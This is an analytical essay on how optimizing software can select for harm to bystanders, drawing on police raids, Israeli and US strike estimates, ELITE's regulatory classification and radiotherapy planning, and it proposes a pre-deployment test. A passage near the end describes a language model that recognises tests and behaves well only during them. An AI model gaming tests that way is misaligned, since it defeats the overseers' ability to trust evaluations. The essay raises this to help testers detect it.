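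Choosing by estimated harm is still usually better than ignoring harm. Suppose the true numbers also vary from place to place, with an average of six and a standard deviation of two. The lowest of ten estimates then averages about 1.6, and the true number at that place averages about 3.8. The police expose about two fewer people than they would by choosing at random, although the estimate implied more than four fewer.

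Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before comparing options:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

Here k is the variance of the true numbers divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In this example k is one half, so an estimate of 1.6 becomes 3.8 and no longer passes a cap of three. To work out k, someone has to find out how large the errors usually are by going back and counting the people who were there.

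### How Israeli officers estimated who was inside

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence staff spent a long time checking how many people were in a house before a strike. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that in this war, officers routinely used a simple model instead. The army had divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as its neighbourhood, so their estimates were not always whole numbers. +972 Magazine explains that if half the neighbourhood had gone, a house that normally held ten people was counted as holding five.

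On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, and most of the neighbourhood had since left. If four fifths had gone, the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house. But dozens of relatives had moved in. Two surviving brothers gave the Times the names of the 52 people who were inside, at least 42 of whom died.

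An error like that isn't random, because people who flee one house often crowd into another, and a model that spreads them evenly over a neighbourhood will tend to miss the fullest buildings. Power cuts make the error worse, since a phone with a dead battery looks the same in the data as one whose owner has left. Human Rights Watch gives the same warning about phone data. It also found that population figures the army had apparently posted online by mistake matched a ten-year-old census. Correcting for the optimizer's curse wouldn't repair this model, because the correction only works if the estimates are right on average.

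Estimates also went out of date. One officer told +972 that the army located a man at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside.

Ynet quotes one of the film's interviewees describing a screen on which officers could click on a building and see how many people a strike might harm, based on detailed information about the residents. A detailed list of prewar residents would still have missed most of the people in the Malakas' house, even though this method sounds more precise than the model of sectors.

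Starting in November 2023, senior American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use drones to check for civilians. The army didn't address the Times's questions about the model, though it said its methods in general follow the law.

The army could have measured the errors by counting the dead afterwards, as it had done in the past. According to +972's sources, it stopped doing so for junior suspects to save time. Eleven officers told the Times that even reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the civilians killed. Under any cap, a house is more likely to pass if the model undercounts the people inside, and without counts afterwards the army had little chance of noticing these errors. This doesn't prove that officers picked houses because the model undercounted their occupants.

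### American estimates

The American record is better documented, though accounts of it conflict. The law professor Gregory McNeal wrote in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* (2011) that fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the military's estimation procedure had caused collateral damage. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of about a hundred air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

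These figures cover different wars and different kinds of strike, so both could be accurate. But the 1% figure depends on the military finding out about the deaths, and Khan and Gopal's visits suggest that the military often didn't.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, explain how estimates of civilian harm fail. They work at CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that advises the US military and has studied about 2,000 incidents of harm to civilians. An estimate describes a single moment, and militaries have no standard way to check whether the scene has changed since. The statistical models behind these estimates assume ordinary patterns of life, which war disrupts. In areas of heavy fighting, families often hide in buildings that soldiers assume are empty. Militaries also don't calibrate the models against what actually happened.

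Lewis and Ilachinski also found that in about half of the Afghan incidents, soldiers mistook civilians for the target. An estimate of collateral damage doesn't count the target, so a strike on two farmers mistaken for fighters can have an estimate of zero and pass any cap. In most of the other cases, nobody had anticipated the harm. That finding comes mainly from American and allied operations with fairly strict limits, and it may not hold for an army that accepts 20 deaths in advance.

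### What sparing bystanders costs

On a single attempt, the police's chance of success is 20 percentage points lower in the street than at the home, and 35 points lower in the yard. They can make up most of the difference by trying again, provided the suspect doesn't find out and flee.

In war, a failed or abandoned attack can have worse consequences. In 2014 the Israeli army struck the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It first phoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone, including al-Najjar, got out unharmed. According to the Times, his militia joined the attacks of 7 October 2023. Three days later the army bombed his siblings' home while he was visiting, this time without warning. The strike killed him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour.

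A warning of that kind lets the target escape along with the bystanders. Waiting may protect bystanders without losing the target. Larry Lewis has long promoted *tactical patience*, taking time to confirm the target and understand the surroundings before attacking, if the situation allows. In one of the CNA report's examples, the crew of an attack helicopter saw two figures digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children.

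Waiting had no downside there, because there was no real target. The harder cases are those where a real target escapes, and Lewis and Ilachinski don't estimate how often that happens. They report that civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20% in the first year after the military adopted changes based on CNA's analysis, and continued to fall. Harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it.

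This is encouraging but not strong evidence. It compares numbers from before and after the change, without a similar force that kept its old rules, and CNA was assessing the results of its own advice. Commanders also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the figures how much patience contributed. Careful intentions don't guarantee a good result either. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but overall harm rose because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people off.

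The comparison with lost targets also leaves out the attacks that harming civilians can provoke. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, compared Afghan districts with similar histories of violence. A typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They found no similar effect in Iraq. B. told +972 that the deaths in Gaza would make it easier for Hamas to recruit. A force that counted these later attacks might find some of its caps too high even by its own military standards.

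### Using AI to notice people

Lewis and Ilachinski propose several uses for AI. One program would monitor the area around a target and raise an alert if anyone walked in, because drone operators often zoom in just before firing and miss people entering the area. Another would compare the images used for a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and flag changes, such as extra cars beside a house. Others would detect when a tracked vehicle had been confused with another, or identify a red cross on a roof.

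Most of these are untested ideas. The report mentions Australian field experiments on recognizing protected symbols and examines whether such tools might have helped in one American drone strike in Kabul. A known mistake is an easy test because the analyst already knows what the software should have noticed.

Better detection would fix missing data, particularly the hours-long gaps between estimate and attack in Gaza, but its value would still depend on the rule applied to the estimate. If the cap is 20 and the estimate rises from eight to nine because a child has come home, the strike is still permitted. If the cap were zero, or the commander preferred to wait, an alert that the child had come home could save the child's life.

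### Removing a class of options

An organization can avoid counting people by ruling out a whole class of options, such as arrests in family homes. In the warrant example, the police would then make the arrest on the street. They only need to know that the building is a house, which is harder to get wrong than the number of children asleep inside.

The rule's obvious drawback is that it also protects a suspect who is at home alone. It can also shift harm to situations it doesn't cover. In 2009, commanders in Afghanistan told their troops to limit air strikes on residential compounds. CNA found that forces became more careful about compounds, but several strikes still hit gatherings of people outdoors. Later guidance covered such gatherings too, and harm from air strikes fell.

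Exceptions cause similar trouble. Soldiers under fire could call in air strikes without the usual approval, and some strikes continued after the danger had passed. Commanders had to spell out that self-defence ends when the threat does. A ban on arrests in homes with an exception for urgent cases would need an equally careful definition of "urgent", or police might soon treat most warrants as urgent.

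### Searching less hard

If the highest-scoring options are the dangerous ones, another remedy is to avoid always choosing the top option. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes a system that starts from a *base distribution*, which lists options, such as the actions a person might ordinarily take, and gives each a probability. The system ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1), and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

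Taylor proves that the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system picked from the base distribution without using the score. The guarantee holds for any kind of harm, even one nobody has thought to measure, because keeping a tenth of the options (q = 0.1) makes each of them at most ten times as likely as before.

The guarantee can be loose for bystanders. If an average place holds three people, setting q = 0.1 ensures only that the expected number is no more than 30. In practice the method can do far better, depending on where the harm lies. In the invented town of a thousand places where only the ten highest-scoring ones are crowded family homes, a search for the top score always finds nine people. If the other places average three, picking at random from the top hundred finds 3.6 on average. But if crowding rises steadily with the score, with a correlation of 0.5,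 picking from the top hundred lowers the average only from 6.2 to about 4.8, and the police lose nearly half of the improvement in score that the full search would have gained.

Random choice also misses some chances to spare people. If the three options in the warrant example are equally likely and q is two thirds, the police go to the home half the time and the street the other half. They succeed 80% of the time and expose 2.5 people on average. On any one attempt, they may still wake the children when a weight or a cap would have sent them elsewhere.

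The guarantee also offers little protection if the base distribution is itself harmful. If a police force used its past arrests as the base distribution, and most were dawn raids on homes, a quantilizer would mostly recommend more dawn raids. An army that chose only among alerts from family homes would strike a family home whatever the value of q.

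## How to test an objective for correlated harm before it is used

Weights, caps and weaker searches all work better when someone knows how many people are near the highest-scoring options. Police could find this out without acting on any recommendations. They could have the software rank real addresses and hours, then check who was there. The table lists the steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the objective as people operate it, with its quotas and thresholds | Hazard analysis, algorithmic impact assessments |
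| 2. List who is near when the event occurs, using data from outside the system | Hazard analysis; the outside count is proposed here |
| 3. Record the options rejected as well as those chosen | Off-policy evaluation |
| 4. Measure lift | Proposed here, with a ratio borrowed from marketing |
| 5. Raise the pressure in simulation and plot harm against score | Research on reward models |
| 6. Remove the bystanders from the simulated data and see whether the choice changes | Proposed here, from causal analysis of incentives |
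| 7. Compare remedies by harm per success | Ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison |
| 8. Fix in advance the result that stops deployment, and keep measuring afterwards | Clinical trials, safety cases, radiotherapy |

The separate methods are mostly well established. Combining them to look for correlated harm is a proposal made here, and it remains untested.

### What the objective is and who is nearby

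The description of the operational objective in step 1 must include any threshold below which the system ignores an option and any quota on the people who use it. For the immigration app ELITE, it must include both the address score and the verbal order to aim for eight arrests a day. Testers can check the description against old cases. If it correctly predicts where police went for only 60 of 100 past arrests, something missing from the description decided many of the other 40.

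An algorithmic impact assessment covers part of this. It is a questionnaire that some public bodies complete before using an automated system, and it asks about the system's purpose, its data and the people affected. Such forms tend to concentrate on the people the system makes decisions about rather than on bystanders, such as a suspect's children.

Hazard analysis is a broader approach. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a system could cause harm even if every part of it works. In one example, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The motion of Washington State's car ferries triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived, although no part of any car had failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed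 Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, which may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards.

STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which acts on something and receives feedback from it. They look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, then work out why a controller might take them. For the warrant, one loss would be harm to a child, and the hazard would be armed officers entering a home where children are asleep. The unsafe action would be recommending that officers go there at 3 a.m. The software might do this because its score has no term for children and its only feedback is whether the police made an arrest.

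Losses in STPA can fall on anyone with a stake in the system, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document any losses they deliberately exclude. If a police force following this advice chose to exclude harm to a suspect's children, it would have to document that exclusion.

*E-LENS* (2025), which builds on STPA, defines a hazard state as one in which a loss could occur but hasn't yet. A raid on an occupied home is a hazard state even if nobody gets hurt. Counting hazard states gives usable data sooner than counting injuries, because a force can learn from a few dozen cases how often it raids occupied homes but might wait years for a serious injury.

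Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three kinds of AI system, including one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies and one that sets insulin doses. They found that the main steps carried over with some adaptation. One difficulty was that people often disagree about which effects of an AI system are harms, as they do about collateral immigration arrests, whereas everyone agrees that a plane should not crash. STPA also doesn't measure how often a hazard arises, so someone still has to measure that separately.

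The count in step 2 should come from outside the system, such as from a school roll or someone who visits a sample of addresses. If the visitor finds 130 people where the police database lists 100, the database is missing almost a quarter of them. Testers should keep these data away from the software so that it can't use the children as a cue.

### Options that nobody chose

Organisations usually record what they did, but detecting selection requires comparing that with what they could have done instead. For each decision, the log in step 3 needs to include the available options, their scores, the number of people at each one and the final choice. If there are thousands of options, the log could cover the fifty highest-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest.

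Without such a log, an evaluator has to judge a new system from the records of an old one. The technique for this is *off-policy evaluation*. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study it for streaming services that want to assess a new recommender before any user sees it. The usual method gives each past result a weight of

(probability that the new system picks this option) / (probability that the old system picked it)

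and averages the weighted results. Suppose a police force used to pick locations by lottery and went to the home for 20% of its warrants, while the new software always goes to the home. Each home visit in the records gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and every other visit gets zero. If 20 of 100 warrants led to homes with four bystanders each, the estimate is 20 × 5 × 4 / 100 = 4, which is correct.

If the force never went to homes, no record gets any weight, so the estimate is zero bystanders. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that the method assigns a value of zero to every option the old system never tried. This error makes a company underrate its new system when the quantity is sales, but makes a dangerous system look safe when the quantity is harm. The error is largest when the old system always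 took its top option, as large commercial systems often do. Tanaka and colleagues avoid it by using natural variation in which items users click on, but raids have no similar source of variation.

Choosing at random would provide the missing data on untried options. Douglas and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against a large error when the evaluator knows nothing about the new system or the likely results. That may be acceptable for podcasts, but a police force can't raid homes at random to find out who gets hurt. It can still measure exposure, because someone can count the people in a house without sending officers in. The effects of a raid, such as injuries or the suspect's flight, remain unknown for untried options, and the evaluator should report them as unknown instead of as zero.

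*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), a paper on advertising auctions, bars a policy from going straight to launch when the logs contain too little relevant data, however good the policy's estimated performance is. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026) compared 19 rules for setting minimum prices, using data from 53 million past auction opportunities. Its method sorts rules into those worth further validation, those that are clearly worse, and those for which the data are inconclusive. A test for correlated harm also needs to allow for an inconclusive result.

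### Calculating lift

*Lift* is the average bystander exposure in the chosen options divided by the average over all the available options. In the warrant example, the software chooses the home, which has four bystanders. The average over the home, the street and the work yard is (4 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 1.67, so the lift is 4/1.67 = 2.4. A lift of 1 means that the ranking exposes as many bystanders as a random choice would on average, and a lift below 1 means that it exposes fewer. Marketers use the same ratio to compare the response rate of a selected group of customers with that of customers in general.

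The result depends heavily on which options count as available. Adding seven empty fields that the suspect never visits would lower the average to 0.5 and raise the lift to 8. Deleting the street and the yard would lower the lift to 1, because only the home would be left. The home alerts that Israeli officers described would have a lift near 1 for this reason, even with a family in almost every house. Testers should therefore settle the list of options before they calculate anything. The list should cover every place and time at which people could realistically have acted, whether or not the software showed it to them, and leave out places with almost no chance of success.

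A test should also report the number of people exposed alongside the lift. A search of a packed market can expose dozens of people with a lift of only 1, while a search at sea might expose almost nobody even if its lift is 5.

Measuring lift doesn't take many cases. In the earlier bell-curve model with ten options and a correlation of 0.5, the police expose 4.5 people on average, compared with an overall average of 3, so the lift is 1.5. The number of people exposed at the chosen place has a standard deviation of about 1.8. After 25 simulated choices, a tester who knew the overall average would measure a lift of 1.5, give or take 0.25, which is enough to distinguish it from 1.

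### Raising the pressure

An objective can look harmless in a small trial but select strongly for harm to bystanders once a faster program compares more options. Researchers who train language models have a standard way to look for a similar problem. A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's answers in place of human judges, and the answers can get worse when another program optimizes that score too hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a larger "gold" reward model to represent people's real preferences. A smaller proxy reward model picked the best of N answers, and the researchers plotted both models' scores as N grew. The curves were regular enough to predict how high the gold score would get with proxies of different sizes.

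*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws such curves from a single batch of 8,192 answers per prompt by averaging over subsets of the batch. Step 5 can use the same method. If the police compared only two of the three options in the warrant example, there would be three possible pairs. The home wins two and the street wins the third, so the average exposure would be (4 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 3.

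| Options compared | Chance of finding the suspect | Bystanders present | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 2.4 |

Comparing three options instead of one raises the chance of an arrest by about a quarter and more than doubles the exposure. For a longer list of n options, the option ranked i-th from the bottom is the highest-ranked in a random subset of size N with probability C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A program can use this formula to calculate the whole curve without drawing any subsets.

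The test has to apply as much selection pressure as real use will. In the invented town of a thousand places, the ten highest-scoring places are homes with nine bystanders each, and the rest average three. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten random places exposes 3.6 people on average. Choosing from a hundred exposes 6.9, and choosing from all thousand exposes nine. A tester who stopped at ten and extended the trend with the bell-curve formula would predict only about four for all thousand. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* likewise found that gold scores could depart from a bell curve, particularly in the tails, which is where a hard search selects.

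Lindner and colleagues describe two related tests from finance. Designers run a trading program on historical data, then feed it extreme inputs to see what it does in new situations. For police software, the extreme inputs might include a school holiday or a power cut that sends several families to one house.

### Finding the link and comparing remedies

For step 6, a tester deletes the family from the simulated data and ranks the options again, once with other evidence of where the suspect is and once without it, as in the causal test of incentives. The tester also has to delete indirect traces such as the family car. Otherwise, software that follows the car to the house will appear not to be using the family. The result helps narrow the choice of remedies, because waiting until the family is away works well only if the software doesn't use the family to locate the suspect.

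Step 7 compares the remedies by the number of bystanders exposed for each arrest. The table does this for the rules already discussed.

| Rule | Chance of an arrest | Bystanders exposed per arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score (home) | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| Random choice between home and street | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| Average of two bystanders per attempt | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| At most three bystanders (street) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
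| Yard, then street, then home if both fail | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| No bystanders (yard) | 0.55 | 0 |

Going to the yard first and the home last produces more arrests than a single raid on the home, with less than a quarter of the exposure per arrest. This assumes a failed attempt doesn't alert the suspect, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a pessimistic guess about how often it does. The comparison should also count harm to other groups. The switch to fishing around floating objects was an almost complete success if only dolphins are counted, but it harmed sharks and turtles.

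### Deciding what would stop deployment

Step 8 sets the limits before anyone sees the data, because people who have spent months on a system will find reasons to accept a disappointing result. Researchers name a clinical trial's main outcome in advance for the same reason. A police force might decide not to use the software if its lift could plausibly be above 1.2, if it exposes more than one bystander per arrest, or if the records are insufficient to determine either. The choice of numbers is a value judgment. The limits can be included in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so that the argument contains a claim the test could prove wrong.

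A team that adjusts its objective until the lift falls below 1.2 may only have fitted the objective to the test addresses, so the final test needs new addresses. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* held back 10.6 million auction opportunities from a later season for this purpose.

Some limits can be absolute. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that the Pentagon's testing office fail any targeting algorithm that recommends a strike where there is a protected emblem, such as the red cross. This rule is easy to check, but it wouldn't help a family at home, because their house displays no emblem.

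A test can easily miss serious harm that is rare. If each use has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the *rule of three*, when an event doesn't occur in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this rule, in line with regulators' requirements, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. If police software passes 300 trials without a serious injury, the injury rate could still be 1%, which would mean 50 serious injuries a year for a force that serves 5,000 warrants a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a serious injury.

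The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 trials took place at family homes, the rate of harm there could still be 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If nobody checked on the children, 300 raids without a recorded injury to a child are weak evidence that children were unharmed.

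Random sampling makes this worse, because it often misses the few highest-scoring options. In the invented town, a random sample of 30 places misses all ten crowded homes about three times in four, although a full search always ends at one of them. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, where a system could choose among 10,000 items, 1,000 observations concentrated on the most promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 spread evenly. Testers should spend most of their effort on the options near the top and sample just enough of the rest to estimate the average.

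### Radiotherapy as a precedent

Hospitals already include harm in an objective and check the result before using it. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, where healthy organs take the place of bystanders, software shapes many beams so that the dose builds up in the tumour. *Inverse planned stereotactic intensity modulated radiotherapy (IMRT)* describes how the planner sets dose limits for the tumour and the organs at risk, with a penalty for breaking each limit, and the program repeatedly adjusts the plan to reduce the total penalty. In a protocol for anal cancer from *Carcinoma of the anal canal*, the limit was 45 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) for the thigh bones, with a priority of 50, and 30 Gy for the external genitals, with a priority of 70. These priorities are weights in the sense used earlier.

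A British and Irish trial, DARS, shows what can happen when planners add one organ to the list. Muscles used in swallowing lie close to many throat tumours, and radiation can damage them so badly that a patient needs a feeding tube. *DARS* (Petkar, Rooney and colleagues, 2016) describes a design in which every patient was to receive the same dose to the tumour, but planners listed the swallowing muscles as an organ at risk for only half of them. The researchers assigned patients to groups after doctors had outlined the tumours, so that nobody could outline them differently for one group.

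*Dysphagia-optimised intensity-modulated radiotherapy versus standard intensity-modulated radiotherapy* (Nutting, Finneran and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 112 patients, those whose plans protected the muscles had an average swallowing score of 77.7 after a year, compared with 70.6 for the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be slight or large. Severe late swallowing problems affected three of 55 patients in the protected group and eight of 55 in the other, but this difference could be due to chance. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Trial results support ‘new gold standard’ for head and neck cancer radiotherapy* (2023) reports no evidence of a difference in survival after about three years, although a trial of this size could miss a modest one.

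Protecting the muscles did little to weaken the tumour treatment, because there were often several ways to treat the tumour equally well, and the software had not previously been set to choose the one that spared the muscles. Where the two aims conflicted, planners put the tumour first and gave no protection to muscle inside the high-dose area. Similarly, a force that raids homes only on nights when the family is away spares the family without reducing the raid's chance of success.

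Radiation kept away from one organ may end up in another. *A Unique Complication Associated with Concurrent Chemoradiation* describes "dose dumping", in which using many beams exposes more of the surrounding tissue to a low dose than conventional treatment would. Among the other side effects DARS tracked, dry mouth was less common in the protected group and hearing loss slightly more common, but the numbers are too small to show whether harm had moved to other organs.

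Medical physicists then check each plan. *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* reports that a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine proposed 151 items for the first review. Further checks follow every week and at the end of treatment. The association's *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* sets a minimum standard for who reviews what, when and how. Practice has been uneven. According to *AAPM task group report 275.S*, a 2015 assessment found that 82 of 114 responding institutions did the first review and 87 did checks during treatment.

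Hospitals also test their checks. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* compared one department's checking routine with the task group's list of possible errors and found five that the routine was poorly suited to catch. *Development of a hybrid automated chart checking, data collection, and analysis system* points out that even a long checklist leaves gaps, because hospitals differ in their equipment and ways of working.

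Radiotherapy is an easier case than policing or war. The patient has agreed to the treatment and benefits from it, a scan shows where the organs are, and the patient comes back for follow-up. The people asleep in a suspect's house have not agreed to anything, may not be in any record, and may never hear from the police afterwards.

### How the test can fail

Any count misses people whom nobody recorded. Radiotherapy can likewise miss harm to healthy tissue, even with scans. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* describes a case in which staff outlined the target wrongly and noticed only during treatment. If they had delivered that session's full dose, part of the liver would have received as much radiation as the session was meant to give the tumour.

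Two independent counts can be used to estimate how many people both missed. Suppose police records list 100 residents, a door-to-door survey finds 120, and 80 people appear in both. The survey found 80% of the people on the police list. If it also found 80% of everyone else, the total is 120/0.8 = 150, which means that ten people are on neither list. The estimate is too low when the same people avoid both the police and the surveyors, as people without legal residence might well do. Nobody has a good remedy for that. In a war, people also move before anyone can update the count, as the Malaka family's relatives did in Gaza.

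Behaviour can change after deployment, when developers retrain the software, families change their habits, or a force moves a program to a city where it was not tested. Just Security suggests that targeting software built to find car bombs may apply old assumptions in new wars. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he had loaded water jugs into his car, and in 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three girls in Lebanon after their family had done the same. Just Security concedes that it is impossible to know how these targets were selected. It proposes that commanders certify, before deployment, that a system has passed tests that account for local civilians and aid workers. Repeating the whole procedure after every significant update and calculating lift every month would also help. These measures help someone notice a change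 sooner, but people may already have been hurt by then.

An operator can also lower a threshold later, as officers said the Israeli army did on days when it had too few targets. Testers can run the test at several thresholds and approve only a stated range, so that a change outside it cancels the approval. The force also has to track total exposure, because if a lower threshold triples the number of raids and each raid exposes as many people as before, total exposure triples while the lift can stay the same. These measures don't restrain a commander who has the authority to ignore the approval, unless someone outside the chain of command can switch the system off.

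Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking any of these steps. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias but withheld the report and the methods behind the strike as classified. Just Security has called for Congress to require disclosure of which algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, including those that only advised a human. An inspector with a security clearance could also examine the rejected options and publish the lift without naming any target. The public would have to trust the inspector, who would depend on the agency for a complete log.

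Finally, a system may behave well only because it recognises the test. Software can do this without being advanced AI. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and fully limited pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. A fixed formula for ranking addresses can't tell whether a case is real, but a language model that reads the case file may detect invented names or an implausibly tidy set of options. Testers can make this harder by replaying real cases and mixing them into ordinary work. They can also compare the lift in tests with the lift in use, and treat a large gap as a warning. A model that can still tell tests from real use will pass every test beforehand, and the comparison will expose it only after it has made real choices.

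## Which rules require such a test, and how systems escape them

None of the main American, European or international rules specifically requires a test for correlated harm, but several require checks that a careful official could use to look for it. The table compares a White House memo for civilian agencies, the European Union's AI Act, two articles of Additional Protocol I, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

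| Rule | What someone must examine | Does it cover the objective? | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Performance, data, effects on privacy and civil rights | The purpose, but not how the system ranks options | A reviewer inside the agency | The agency stops using the AI or waives the requirement |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties not yet in force) | Foreseeable risks, groups of people affected | The developer must document it | Mostly the developer | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
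| Article 36 | Whether the law would prohibit a new weapon or method | Only if the software counts as one | The state itself | The state may not use it unlawfully |
| Article 57 | The target, means and likely civilian harm of each attack | No, but commanders must compare options | The commander | The commander cancels or suspends the attack |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Whether a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions | No | Pentagon officials | Officials withhold approval or grant a waiver |

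### How ELITE avoided the American test

The White House budget office sent *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, to federal agencies in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public's privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

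An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the AI, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

"The public" includes a suspect's children and neighbours, so an assessor could ask how they would be affected. But the memo doesn't require anyone to ask how the software ranks its options or who was near the options it rejected. An agency could report that 95% of its addresses are correct and never find out that the software favours the most crowded addresses.

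The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and tracking people's locations. An agency can override this presumption in writing, as the Department of Homeland Security did for ELITE, the app that shows immigration officers possible targets on a map. The department's *AI Use Case Inventory* justifies this by stating that ELITE outputs only "normalized address data", which means addresses that a language model has extracted from records such as warrants and put into a standard form. It also states that officers check these addresses before acting and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation.

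Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues contrast this description with sworn testimony in Oregon that the map leads officers to denser areas. That testimony is hard to reconcile with a tool that only tidies up addresses. It doesn't establish that the map sent officers to Woodburn. However, the memo's wording is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so an app could qualify even if it was one of several reasons for going there.

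The officers' checks don't settle whether ELITE is high-impact either, because under the memo AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The checks may also be weak. One deportation officer told Loftus that ELITE is among the first applications new officers receive and that they can open it before their background checks are complete.

The department could make a stronger argument from the memo's scope. The memo applies only to the parts of a system that use AI, and it excludes software that just follows rules written by people. ELITE uses a language model to read addresses. If its map and the tool for drawing shapes on it are ordinary software, the memo doesn't cover them, even though they are the features most likely to send officers to crowded places. A rule about AI can therefore miss a harmful objective even when everyone applies it correctly.

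The department also reclassified many systems besides ELITE. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department called high-impact and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the AI only supported a decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, gives the example of border towers that detect people and alert agents. The department says the AI "merely alerts" them. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

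The high-impact label doesn't guarantee a test before use. Mobile Fortify, the facial recognition app that officers used in Woodburn, had the label and had been in use since May 2025, but ICE still hadn't finished its impact assessment in January 2026.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the missing safeguards in July. By then, ICE had relabelled a licence-plate tool, in use since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted its entries on safeguards. The memo exempts pilots if they are small and short. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

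Outsiders may have no way to contest a classification. The memo states that it creates no rights for the public, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the decision on ELITE. The department's chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time.

### The EU AI Act

On paper, the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a test for correlated harm. Its list of high-risk uses includes profiling people during criminal investigations, and EU law defines profiling to include predicting a person's location or movements. Police software that forecasts where a suspect will be is therefore probably high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must document what the system is designed to optimise, identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also consider whether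 the system is likely to harm children.

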